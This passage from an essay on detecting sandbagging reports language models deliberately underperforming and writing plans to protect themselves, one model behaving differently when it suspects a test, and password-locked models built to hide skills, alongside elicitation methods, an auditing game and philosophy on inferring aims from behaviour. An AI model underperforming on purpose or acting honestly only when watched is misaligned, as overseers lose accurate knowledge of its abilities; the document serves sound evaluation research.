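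*Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) measured how much such results depend on the wording of the threat. The control note said low scores would trigger unlearning. A short handwritten note said scores above 50% would trigger it. For a third condition, another language model rewrote the handwritten note up to ten times, tracking how far each version lowered the scores. The table gives the accuracy of three older models on 600 questions per condition.

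| Model and subject | Low scores penalised | High scores penalised, handwritten note | High scores penalised, rewritten note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, arithmetic | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, science | 80.3% | 80.8% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, arithmetic | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 81.8% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |
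| Llama-3.3-70B, science | 73.5% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

A tester who used only the handwritten note would have found almost no sandbagging. The rewritten notes warned of irreversible damage, used invented technical terms and quoted other copies of the model that had supposedly lost their abilities. With these notes, GPT-4o-mini got 4.0% of the multiple-choice arithmetic questions right. That is below chance unless the questions had far more options than usual, and a score below chance shows that the model could identify the right answers and was avoiding them.

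A model can plan to sandbag with little effect on its score, so the smaller drops in science do not mean that the models tried to fail less often there. Chaudhary found that on 78% of the science questions GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly in the control condition, the model wrote out a plan to fail but still gave the right answer. This happened on only about 4–8% of such questions in arithmetic. In one example, the model wrote that it would select B to protect itself, then submitted the correct answer, A.

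### Threats that work as instructions

A large gap shows that the note changed the model's answers, but the model may not have been protecting itself. Developers train language models to do what users want, even when users only hint at it. If a note explains at length that high scores lead to disaster, a model may reasonably conclude that the note's author wants a low score. A note full of warnings from damaged copies of the model also reads like science fiction, and the model may be continuing the story. Apollo Research found that goals stated in GPT-5's instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved, which fits both explanations.

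To try to rule out simple obedience, Chaudhary took 2,419 questions that GPT-4o-mini and Llama had got wrong only with the rewritten note, and replaced the models' written reasoning with the reasoning from the control condition. In 99.3% of these cases, the original reasoning had mentioned the test or a strategy for it, and the replacement restored the right answer. Chaudhary concludes that the models chose wrong answers because of their reasoning about the evaluation.

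That doesn't rule out obedience. The control reasoning usually contains a correct solution, so it would probably restore the right answer whatever caused the wrong one. A model that took the note as a request to fail would also mention this in its reasoning before choosing a wrong letter. The experiment shows that the answers depend on the written reasoning, but not whether that reasoning expresses self-protection, obedience or role-play.

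An experimenter could separate these explanations by applying the penalty to a different model while keeping the wording as similar as possible. A model that takes the note as a hint to fail should still fail, but one protecting its own abilities would have less reason to. If the tested model failed just as often, self-protection would be a poor explanation.

Chaudhary's control also makes the gap harder to interpret because it penalises low scores, whereas Tice and colleagues' control includes no penalties. Part of the gap could come from extra effort under the control note. This hardly matters when accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 4%, but it could explain a gap of a few points. A third condition with no stated consequences would show how much each note changes the score.

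If a model gets 98% of the questions right in one condition, it can do arithmetic, whichever of these explanations accounts for its failure in the other. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do should therefore use its higher score as a lower bound on its ability. The model's reasons matter when the tester wants to predict whether it would sandbag in a test that has no second condition for comparison.

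### When a model recognises the test

A model that notices it is being tested with and without an incentive to score low may do equally well in both conditions, like a claimant who realises that the examiner is comparing his results. This possibility makes GPT-5.5's results harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's system card, it was the first OpenAI model tested by Apollo Research that did not sandbag on any task of this kind. On two sets of questions, it got 100% right in both conditions. On a third, it got 99.6% right when it had an incentive to score below 50%. The card doesn't give its accuracy on the third set without the incentive, but it can't have been more than 0.4 percentage points higher.

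On that third set, however, the model's written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test in 52% of the samples with the incentive and in none without it. In some samples, it called the exercise a sandbagging or deception test. The incentive seems to have made the model suspect a test. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have one but answer honestly when it suspects that someone is checking.

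In the other 48% of the samples, the model expressed no suspicion in writing, and it still answered at least 99% of them correctly, even if all its wrong answers were among them. Written suspicion therefore can't explain its honest answers there. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it does. OpenAI warns more generally in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and should be considered alongside the evidence that the model recognises tests.

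*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models behaved differently when they believed they were being tested, including *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025). Its own experiment shows how much a model's belief about the test can matter. Haroen and colleagues instructed Kimi K2.6, a large model from a Chinese company, to pursue a goal and hide it from its developers. They then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions, either alone or with a note that good results would count as a sign that it could sabotage research.

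Kimi sandbagged on 43% of the questions with the note and on none without it. Its written reasoning shows that the difference depended on whether it believed the note. It sandbagged about 95% of the time in the 42% of attempts where it believed the note, but only about 6% of the time in the half where it doubted the note.

The researchers then fine-tuned Kimi on invented documents that made the note's claims seem true. After this, the model rarely doubted the note and sandbagged on 96% of the questions that came with it, but still answered all the others honestly. Before the fine-tuning, the incentive contrast had revealed less than half of the behaviour, although the researchers had told the model to do it.

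Haroen and colleagues let the model notice that it is being tested, but change what it believes will follow from a high score. They therefore don't have to hide the test, which testers often try to do and which is difficult with a capable model. The tester on the card test could do something similar by first convincing the man that the result will decide his compensation.

The method's main weakness is that the fine-tuning may create the behaviour it is meant to reveal. Documents about models that lose their abilities after a high score could teach an honest model to fail. The procedure produced no false alarm when the researchers applied it to an ordinary model, GPT OSS 120B, but that test concerned honesty towards a customer, not sandbagging. They also checked 13 open models and found none that hid its aims without instructions to do so. If they fine-tuned Kimi on the same documents without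 the instruction to hide a goal, a high rate of sandbagging would suggest that the documents had taught it to fail.

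## Language models trained to hide a skill

A model that recognises a test of its honesty may answer honestly until the test is over. Testers who have the model's parameters, or *weights*, can also copy the model, retrain the copy or randomly change its weights, and test it again, which no clinician could do with a claimant. If the altered copy does much better than the original, the original may have been hiding some of its ability.

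To check whether such methods work, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know, so they build *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to show a certain behaviour. As with Orne's pretenders, the researchers know the truth before they run the test.

### Locking a skill behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced the most common kind of model trained to hide a skill. They fine-tune a model to imitate a skilled model's answers when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker model's answers when it doesn't. For coding problems, the weaker model had about a seventh as many parameters. The finished model writes good code when the prompt contains the password and poor code otherwise.

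Because the researchers know the password, they can measure what the model is hiding. They then try to bring out the skill without the password, which is called *elicitation*, and work out how much of the gap they have closed:

share of the gap recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 25% without the password, 85% with it and 70% after elicitation, the elicitation method has recovered 45 points of the 60-point gap, or 75%.

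A locked model reacts to a string of characters, like the model that gave wrong answers to anyone called Alice. It therefore belongs at the conditioned level of Mitchell's scale and does not misreport deliberately. It may also be too easy a test. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that if almost anything unlocks a model organism, a method's success on it shows only that the lock is weak. The organism must also still have the knowledge, or researchers will have nothing to find.

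### Training on correct solutions

The most direct way to unlock a model is to fine-tune it on correct solutions. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with locked models for coding, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining what is wrong with code. When the answers were long texts, a single solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. This may be because a correct letter out of four carries at most two bits of information, while a worked solution shows the model a whole way of answering.

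When the researchers locked a model on several subjects, training it on solutions from one of them usually restored its performance on the rest, even if each subject had its own password. Training on solutions from a subject they had never locked was much less effective.

Later experiments show that the result depends heavily on how the skill is locked. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for recovering hidden skills. Fine-tuning could recover them, while prompting worked for multiple-choice questions but not for writing code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed amount to a model's internal states as it runs, did not recover them. Hofstätter and colleagues also built a harder lock by adding *circuit-breaking*, further training that scrambles the internal states when the password is missing.

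*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested several methods on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, then on a circuit-broken model. The table shows how much of the gap each method recovered.

| Method | Password lock only | Circuit-breaking added |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 90–103% | 19% or less |
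| Random noise in the weights | 0–3% | not reported |
| Setting an internal value to its unlocked level | 94–101% | −11% |
| Setting the same value to zero | 6–101% | 19% or less |

The circuit-broken model still had the skill. With the password, its accuracy was within four percentage points of its original level. A tester who fine-tuned it, saw little improvement and concluded that it lacked the skill would have been wrong.

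The third row may explain why steering had failed. Le and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal states that separates locked from unlocked answers. In one model, the value along this direction was about −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. As they raised it, accuracy stayed low until the value reached roughly 31, about 61% of the way, and then rose steeply. Raising the value only to zero therefore leaves such a model locked, but raising it to 68 unlocks it.

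This method needs recordings of the model answering honestly, which a tester who suspects sandbagging may not have. When Le and colleagues didn't use the password, they recovered only about 28%. Recordings from a different kind of sandbagger don't help much either. The direction for models told to fail was almost unrelated to the direction for models fine-tuned to fail, and applying the first direction to the fine-tuned models recovered almost nothing.

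Fine-tuning can also work poorly on models with ordinary locks. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had built from the language model Mistral. Unlike the "base" versions, the "instruct" versions had been trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
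|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The figures are accuracies, not shares of the gap. On the models with only a password lock, showing five solved examples worked far better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs on the locked base model. Niyigaba and colleagues may have fine-tuned on too few examples. Elsewhere in their study they trained on as few as four, but Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The examples also came from a general-knowledge test, while Hofstätter and colleagues had locked the models on questions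 about dangerous subjects.

The models that scored near zero may have given no readable answers, because circuit-breaking can turn a model's text into nonsense and adding noise makes this more likely. A below-chance score shows knowledge only if the subject gives one of the permitted answers on every trial, so these scores probably don't show that the models knew the answers.

### Adding random noise

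*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* describes a method that, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't require correct solutions. It only adds a small random number to each weight. If a model is already doing its best, this noise should rarely help and will eventually ruin its performance. If the model is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt whatever makes it fail before destroying the skill, in which case its score would rise at first and then fall.

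The researchers tried 100 levels of noise and repeated the series five times with new random numbers. They divided the best score by the score without noise to get an *improvement ratio*. Across the models and question sets, honest models had average ratios of 1.00 to 1.14, and sandbagging models had average ratios of 1.18 to 10.3. Most of the sandbagging models had been told to do badly, and two were password-locked. A simple classifier that used only the ratio was right about 96% of the time on models left out of its training.

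Honest models can have ratios above 1 because the best of 500 attempts will often beat the original score by luck. The ratio also depends on how low the original score is. The model with a ratio of 10.3 must have started below 10%, since no score can exceed 100%. The questions mostly had four options, so guessing would have given about 25%. The test for feigned blindness would probably have exposed this model without any noise. Even noise that destroyed its knowledge completely would have raised its score to about 25%.

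Tice and colleagues tested Mistral Large with their developers' note against high arithmetic scores. The model solved only 20 of 30 problems, although no instruction told it to fail. Its written reasoning included the claim that right answers might endanger its release. Two of the noisy copies solved all 30, which shows that the model could do the arithmetic, and their reasoning didn't mention the note's incentives. The noise may have removed a tendency to fail on purpose, or just made the model attend less to the note.

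Other researchers have had less success with noise. As the tables show, it produced almost no improvement in Le and colleagues' locked models and little in the Mistral ones. When Niyigaba and colleagues told four models to fail a general-knowledge test, the effect of noise on the average score ranged from a one-point loss to a 29-point gain.

Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Suppose a model scores 5% when locked and 65% with the password, and noise raises the locked score to 15%. The improvement ratio is 3, but noise has recovered only 10 of the 60 points, or 17% of the gap. Noise may also work better on a model instructed to fail than on one trained to fail.

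Niyigaba and colleagues suggest disturbing the model more selectively. They look for *attention heads*, small components of a model that pass information between words, whose links to related heads weaken most when the model sandbags. Switching these off raised all four models' scores more than switching off random heads did on average, and it lowered the honest versions' scores by at most 1.25 points. But to find the right heads, a tester first has to compare how the model behaves when it is honest and when it isn't.

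### When nobody can supply the right answers

Future models may have skills that no available teacher can match. The tester then has to train them on weaker solutions or reward them for good answers.

Greenblatt and colleagues imitated the first situation by training locked models on solutions from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model. The locked models became better than Llama-7B but often stayed well below their own hidden level, however many solutions they saw, so a test of this kind can underestimate what a model can do. The researchers note that Anthropic had used solutions from an earlier version of Claude when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills.

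A tester who can recognise good answers but not produce them can instead use *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. In one version, the model attempts 640 problems, the researchers train it on the 64 best answers, and they repeat this 50 times. A locked model that is right 10% of the time produces about 64 right answers in the first round, enough to fill the training set, but one that is right only 1% of the time produces about six, so the other 58 or so training examples are wrong.

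Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked models imitated a very poor student and seldom got anything right. It failed completely on a model that gave random output when locked, because there was nothing good to reward. Training on middling solutions first and then using reinforcement learning often reached high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

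These locked models did not try to protect themselves from the training. Earlier research has found that models can keep unwanted behaviour through training meant to remove it.

### An auditing game

It is easier to unlock a model known to be locked than to tell a locked model from honest ones. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried the harder problem at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A red team of three or four people made five models, and a blue team of similar size had to say which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

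Every sandbagger had to score at least 10 points higher on at least one task when given its password. A harmless model could not score more than 5 points below the model it came from. The red team could also give any model odd habits that didn't affect its accuracy, to make harmless models look suspicious. To win, the blue team had to rate each sandbagger at least 90% likely to be sandbagging and each harmless model at most 50% likely, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

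In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team identified one of the two sandbaggers and did not mislabel any other model as one. One of the two sandbaggers had learned from examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and it sometimes made mistakes that looked deliberate. For the final game, the red team instead trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a real, weaker 8-billion-parameter one.

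| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion before training | After training | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% | Wrong |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% | Right |
| Maple | Harmless, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% | Right |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks, overused double negatives | 93% | 49% | Wrong |
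| Yew | Harmless, a weak model made to look larger | 95% | 95% | Wrong |

The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the models but wasn't allowed to train them, and it got only Oak right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. The blue team probably exaggerated its percentages, because the rules rewarded confident accusations, but its ranking was also poor. It rated Cedar the least suspicious and recommended it as the only model fit for release.

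Cedar's mistakes looked like those of the weaker model it imitated, a small Llama model. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list, Cedar correctly answered 11 when given its password but answered 8 without it. The Llama model also miscounted. Nothing in Cedar's reasoning suggested that it could do better.

Yew was a copy of the small Llama model, with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had the original as a trusted comparison but was still 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging, because it had expected a more capable model and interpreted ordinary failures as suspicious. An automated reader of Baobab's answers made a similar mistake when it flagged a score of 49.9% on difficult science questions as suspicious, partly because the score was so close to 50%.

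The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned copies on a single correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model, and looked for large improvements. Cedar improved so much on several tasks that the blue team correctly changed its mind about it. The team also became less suspicious of Maple. But it ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking tasks, and training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking. The team therefore cleared Oak, which it had correctly accused of sandbagging before.

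The game and the follow-up experiments covered ten methods in total. Taylor and colleagues tried some of them only after the game, when they knew which models had been trained to hide a skill.

| Method | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Implausible mistakes | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on harmless models |
| Changing the prompt | Sudden improvements | Some harmless models improved more than Cedar |
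| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation | Traces of its training | Sandbaggers gave away no more than harmless models |
| Deception probes | Internal signs of dishonesty | Pointed to Cedar, but double negatives set them off |
| Sandbagging probes | Internal signs of deliberate failure | About as useful as deception probes, and missed Oak |
| Sparse autoencoders | Suspicious features in the internal states | Promising, but an honest model also had one |
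| Noise | Improvement after random damage | Separated the models poorly |
| Training on the same task | Improvement after one correct solution | Unlocked both sandbaggers, but some harmless models improved |
| Training on a different task | Improvement that carries over | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Improvement in general | Helped neither sandbagger |

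A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, and a *sparse autoencoder* breaks those states down into features that researchers can try to label. The deception probes gave consistently high readings for Cedar, so they would have helped the blue team before it could train the models, but the team did not trust them enough to act on them. The rules also barred the red team from training models to defeat such detectors, though earlier research has shown that this can be done.

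### Why harmless models confused the testers

After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training Oak on one solution to a hacking task would have raised its score by 35 points. With that result, the blue team would probably have recognised Oak as a sandbagger. But harmless models can also improve with training. Baobab gained 10 points on the difficult science questions, so the blue team kept accusing it of sandbagging. The trusted small Llama model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks.

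Harmless models can also improve, so improvement alone doesn't show that a model was sandbagging. A harmless model may do badly because it misunderstands the format, gives up too soon or uses its tools clumsily, and a good example can correct all of these problems. The blue team also kept the highest-scoring checkpoint from training, which makes a lucky gain more likely for any model.

Suppose one model in 20 is a sandbagger, all sandbaggers gain at least 10 points from training, and a fifth of harmless models do too. Among 1,000 models, 50 sandbaggers and 190 harmless models would gain that much, so accusing every model that did would be wrong nearly 80% of the time. A threshold of 30 points would have avoided a false accusation against Baobab and still caught Oak on the hacking tasks. But it would miss a sandbagger that hides only 15 points, and the right threshold varies by task. At tic-tac-toe,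 one example raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, whether or not they were sandbagging.

The red team's odd habits also caused confusion, and real models might have fewer of them. The study can't give reliable detection rates because it had only ten models in the two games and one blue team. But the problem of harmless improvement would also arise in a real audit, because nobody can be sure that an honest model was already doing its best.

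*Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the study, therefore separates removing sandbagging from detecting it. A tester who wants to know how well a model can hack can train every model on a good example and record the new score, without deciding which ones were hiding something. The institute still wants to detect sandbagging, since a model that hides a skill may also deceive in other ways. Outside testers also often don't get the access to a model that training requires, and open-ended tasks such as research may have no examples of excellent work to train on.

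### Does training reveal a skill or teach it?

When a model improves after training, it may already have had the skill, or the training may have taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that, outside experiments with locked models, it is not always clear which happened. They say a model has a skill if some reasonable prompt gets the model to use it without supplying the skill itself. A prompt to translate from French is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. The same distinction applies to training examples.

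The opponent in the tic-tac-toe example always made the same replies, so a model could win by copying the example's moves, even if it had never understood the game. By contrast, suppose a model correctly answers 25% of 1,000 four-option biology questions, then 70% after training on the answers to 100 questions about other facts. Those answers contain at most 200 bits of information. Training on them may have led the model to answer as well as it could, but it can't have taught the model several hundred new facts.

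The less training data there is, and the less it has to do with the particular test questions, the harder it is to attribute a large improvement to teaching. A model that can write complex programs after training on one solution must already have known most of what it needed, but a model that required 100,000 solutions may well have learned from them.

Some of Greenblatt and colleagues' results are especially hard to explain as teaching. Locked models trained on Llama-7B's solutions became better than Llama-7B itself, so at least part of their skill must have come from elsewhere. The researchers also trained locked models on the weak model's answers, which were no better than what the locked models already produced, and performance still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. In these cases, training seems to have weakened the lock without supplying the skill.

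A model that needs more training data to show a skill may still have had the skill before that training, because some locks are harder to remove than others. Greenblatt and colleagues compared small models trained to apply a sequence of simple functions to numbers. Some had been locked from the start of their training, and others had learned the skill first and been locked later. Both kinds had the skill, but the models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to reach the same level. A lock that develops during a model's original training might therefore be harder to remove than the usual password lock.

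Training a model to reveal a hidden skill can also teach it something new, as may have happened with Oak. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by only 13 points, but training on one solution raised it by 35. If the password removes the lock completely, the extra 22 points can't come from skill the lock was hiding. The training may have taught Oak to use its tools better, or brought out a skill that it had failed to use even when unlocked. A tester without the password would have seen only the 35-point gain and could have greatly overestimated the sandbagging.

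Random noise avoids most of this ambiguity because it contains no information about the test. Information enters only when the researchers pick the best result. Picking one of 500 noisy copies supplies at most log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits, which may explain a few lucky answers but not ten more correct solutions to arithmetic problems, so Mistral Large must already have been able to solve them. Noise unlocks fewer models than fine-tuning does, but a large improvement from noise is better evidence that the skill was already there.

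The best way to check whether fine-tuning taught the model a skill or revealed one it was hiding would be to fine-tune a similar model, known to lack the skill, on the same examples. If the suspected sandbagger improves after one example and the other model needs thousands, the fine-tuning probably didn't teach the skill. The blue team could make this comparison only roughly, because its trusted model was much smaller than Cedar and Oak. Outside the laboratory, a similar model that lacks the skill may not exist.

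Fine-tuning on one example may reveal a skill the model was hiding or teach it the last part of a skill it almost had. For some decisions, this difference hardly matters. If one example is enough to make a seemingly harmless model good at hacking, anyone who can fine-tune it can do the same in either case. The difference matters when the tester wants to know whether the original low score was a sign of hiding, because a model that was only close to having the skill did not yet have a skill to hide.

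## Whether behaviour can reveal classifications and aims together

Retraining a copy of a model can show that the model had a skill, but not why it failed to use it. The model may have wanted a low score, taken a note as a request to fail, or simply lacked its password. The same problem arises with people, and some philosophers think that behaviour alone can't solve it. Their argument has two premises:

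1. What a subject does depends jointly on what it registers, what it wants and what it believes.
2. Different combinations of these can lead to exactly the same behaviour.

If both are true, behaviour alone can't show which combination of classification and aim produced it. The four men each picked the green card about 50 times out of 100, though each had a different combination.

### Where the argument comes from

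Philosophers first used this argument against *behaviourism*, the view that talk about minds is really talk about what people do or would do. Chisholm (1957), in *Perceiving*, tried out a behaviourist definition on which a person expects an event if he is in a bodily state that the event would fulfil or that its absence would disrupt.

Suppose that Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within 25 minutes. Mistaking a stranger for her would fulfil something in him, but meeting her and taking her for someone else would not. If he thinks the railway station is the bus terminal, finding her there would surprise him. If he doesn't care much about her, her absence may not disturb him. Chisholm could repair the definition only by adding what Jones perceives, believes and wants, which are the things a behaviourist was trying to define. He left open whether the simplest expectations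 of animals and infants might escape the problem.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block credits the general objection to Chisholm and to Geach's *Mental Acts, Their Content and their Object* (1957). In Block's example, a man who wants an ice cream cone won't take one if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or if he would rather not owe anyone a favour. Block also gives a case much closer to malingering, in which someone may groan either because he is in pain and has ordinary preferences, or because he is in no pain and badly wants to seem to be.

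Putnam (1965) gives the best-known examples in *Brains and Behavior*. His "super-spartans" have trained themselves never to wince, scream or clench their fists when in pain, though they still say in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. He then imagines "super-super-spartans", who also never talk about pain and pretend not to know the word. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but nothing they do shows it. If such people are possible, being in pain does not entail behaving in any particular way.

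All this counts against *defining* mental states by behaviour. Testers only want to infer them, which requires less. Putnam compares pain to a disease. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms, but after discovering the virus, they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The symptoms were still good evidence in most cases. The argument would undermine such tests only if it showed that even a large amount of behaviour is poor evidence about the mind.

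### Opposite goals and the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, come closer to showing this. They were interested in computer programs that watch people and infer what they want. They assume that the observer already knows the subject's whole *policy*, which is what the subject would do in every possible situation. The observer then tries to split the policy into two parts. A *reward function* gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. A *planner* turns those values into actions, and includes all of the subject's biases and errors of reasoning. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, the pair fits the subject when

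p(R) = π.

Consider a man who always points to the red card when a tester asks for the green one. At least three pairs fit him.

| Value of pointing to red | Value of pointing to green | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Choose the action with the highest value |
| −1 | +1 | Choose the action with the lowest value |
| 0 | 0 | Point to red, whatever the values are |

In the first row, the man pursues his goal perfectly. In the second, he has the opposite goal and defeats himself every time. The same trick works for any subject. For any planner p, we can define a reversed planner −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

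−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the reversed pair always fits as well as the original. The planner in the third row ignores the values, so it would fit the man whatever he wanted. This proves that any reward function at all is compatible with any policy.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. Adding two minus signs to a program for one pair turns it into a program for the opposite pair, so the two lengths differ by at most a small constant. This measure therefore can't show which sign is right.

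Preferring simpler pairs also doesn't rule out pairs like the one in the third row. Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than any pair that fits it. A short instruction then turns the policy into a planner that always follows it and ignores rewards. The resulting pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

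Armstrong and Mindermann proved these two results only for programming languages that can express the steps briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the true description is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person is much more complex than the strange pairs. For example, it would have to include exactly how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts what they will pay for wine less.

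A small constant may also have a large effect. If each extra bit halves a description's probability, a five-bit difference makes one pair 32 times as probable as its opposite. But that advantage would come from the programming language, since both pairs predict the same actions.

Watching the subject in more situations may not help. If an observer knows that the subject always chooses the best action, enough different environments will reveal its preferences, except for the scale on which to measure them. If the observer doesn't know how rational the subject is, reversing both its assumed aims and its assumed way of choosing gives the same predictions in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about what people are likely to want or how well they reason. They point out that people must share some of these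 assumptions, because they often agree in their judgements of one another.

### The man who always picks red

However we explain this man's behaviour, it depends on where the green card is: he points right when it is on the left and left when it is on the right. All three pairs in the table predict this, so each needs a planner that responds differently to the two arrangements. Armstrong and Mindermann's result leaves his goal completely open, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether he tells the cards apart.

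The same is true of more ordinary explanations.

| Explanation | When asked for green | When asked for red | When asked for the colour of grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to be wrong | Red | Green | Red |
| He has swapped the two words | Red | Green | Green |
| He wants to please the tester, but always does the opposite of what he intends | Red | Green | Red |
| He likes red and ignores the question | Red | Red | Red |

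The extra questions separate some of these explanations, though a man who wanted the tester to think he had swapped the words could answer the question about grass correctly. A man who wants to be wrong and a man who does the opposite of what he intends would give the same answers throughout. But under every explanation, the man responds to a difference between the cards. If he did not, he would pick red 100 times out of 100 in only about one in 10³⁰ tests. As in the earlier argument about information, this assumes that the tester places the cards at random and that colour is the only cue.

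The philosophers are therefore right that behaviour can't identify the whole combination of perceptions, wants and beliefs, but it may still reveal some of the parts. If every combination that could have produced the behaviour includes the same part, the behaviour is evidence for that part.

Vorobeva, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly, in *Behavioral Evidence is Still Insufficient to Identify Consciousness*, overlook this when they write that behaviour can't single out *any* internal property in non-human subjects. One of their examples is a table that lists a suitable answer to every possible input. It could imitate a conscious being without any of the processes that consciousness may require. Even so, if the table gives different answers to two questions, it must contain different entries for them. (Nobody could build one for serious use. According to Smith and colleagues, a table of everything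 the language model GPT-3 could say would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.)

Vorobeva and colleagues have a stronger case about consciousness itself. Palminteri and Wu, whom they criticise, reply that scientists don't need proof because Bayesian reasoning can make a hypothesis probable on incomplete evidence. Vorobeva and colleagues answer that Bayesian reasoning can't turn an insufficient reason into a sufficient one. That standard would rule out most of science. However, Bayesian reasoning can't help choose between two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, as with the hypnotised people and the pretenders whose answers to touch looked alike.

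### What each conclusion needs

Some conclusions about how a subject sorts things require much stronger assumptions about the subject than others.

| Conclusion | What the tester must get right | What the tester must assume about the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Some difference registers | Random placement and enough trials | Nothing about aims |
| A particular property, such as colour, registers | The above, with no other property giving the answer away | Nothing about aims |
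| The boundary or threshold lies exactly here | The above, with finely graded stimuli | It uses the standard the tester has in mind |
| The ability is absent | A test that the ability would help with | It would have used the ability if it had it |

To find out which property a man can detect, a tester can vary colour and brightness separately, so that green and red cards are each sometimes light and sometimes dark. If the man consistently picks green, he must be responding to colour. If he consistently picks the lighter card, he can tell light from dark, but the tester can't conclude that he is unable to tell red from green, because he may be ignoring colour to look colour-blind.

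Boundaries between categories are harder to infer. Suppose that ten cards shade gradually from red to green, and a man reliably calls the first six red and the rest green. He must register a difference between the sixth and seventh cards, because he could not reliably separate them if they looked identical to him. Swapping the two words would not move the dividing line. But he could have decided to draw it after the fourth card, just as volunteers can shift a criterion on request. To learn where he normally draws the line, the tester has to assume that he is answering by his usual standard.

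Without that assumption, a measured threshold is only an upper limit on the true one, as it was for Blough's pigeons.

It is also hard to work out which things a subject groups together. Chisholm discusses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's proposal that a word's meaning for a speaker is the condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Karl, a German speaker, sees a fox and calls it *Hund* (dog). He may group foxes with dogs, or he may distinguish the two and have mistaken this fox for a dog. Considering only what he usually calls foxes won't help if this is the only one he has ever met. Chisholm concludes that the proposal has to mention what Karl believes about the animal.

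Some questions about grouping may have no exact answer even for an honest subject. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says he left his keycard at home. He may believe it is on the bed, somewhere in the bedroom or in a coat pocket, or he may have no belief that specific.

Saying that an ability is absent requires the strongest assumption. Block distinguishes a *disposition*, what a system will do given a certain input, from a *capacity*, what it would do if it also had suitable beliefs and desires and working limbs. A man who feigns blindness has no disposition to say which side a lamp lights up on, but he has the capacity. A test directly measures only what he does with the beliefs and desires he has that day. A tester who concludes that he lacks the capacity must assume that no other beliefs or desires would have changed his answers.

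None of these conclusions is about awareness. People with blindsight can respond to a difference that they sincerely deny seeing.

### Working out beliefs and desires together

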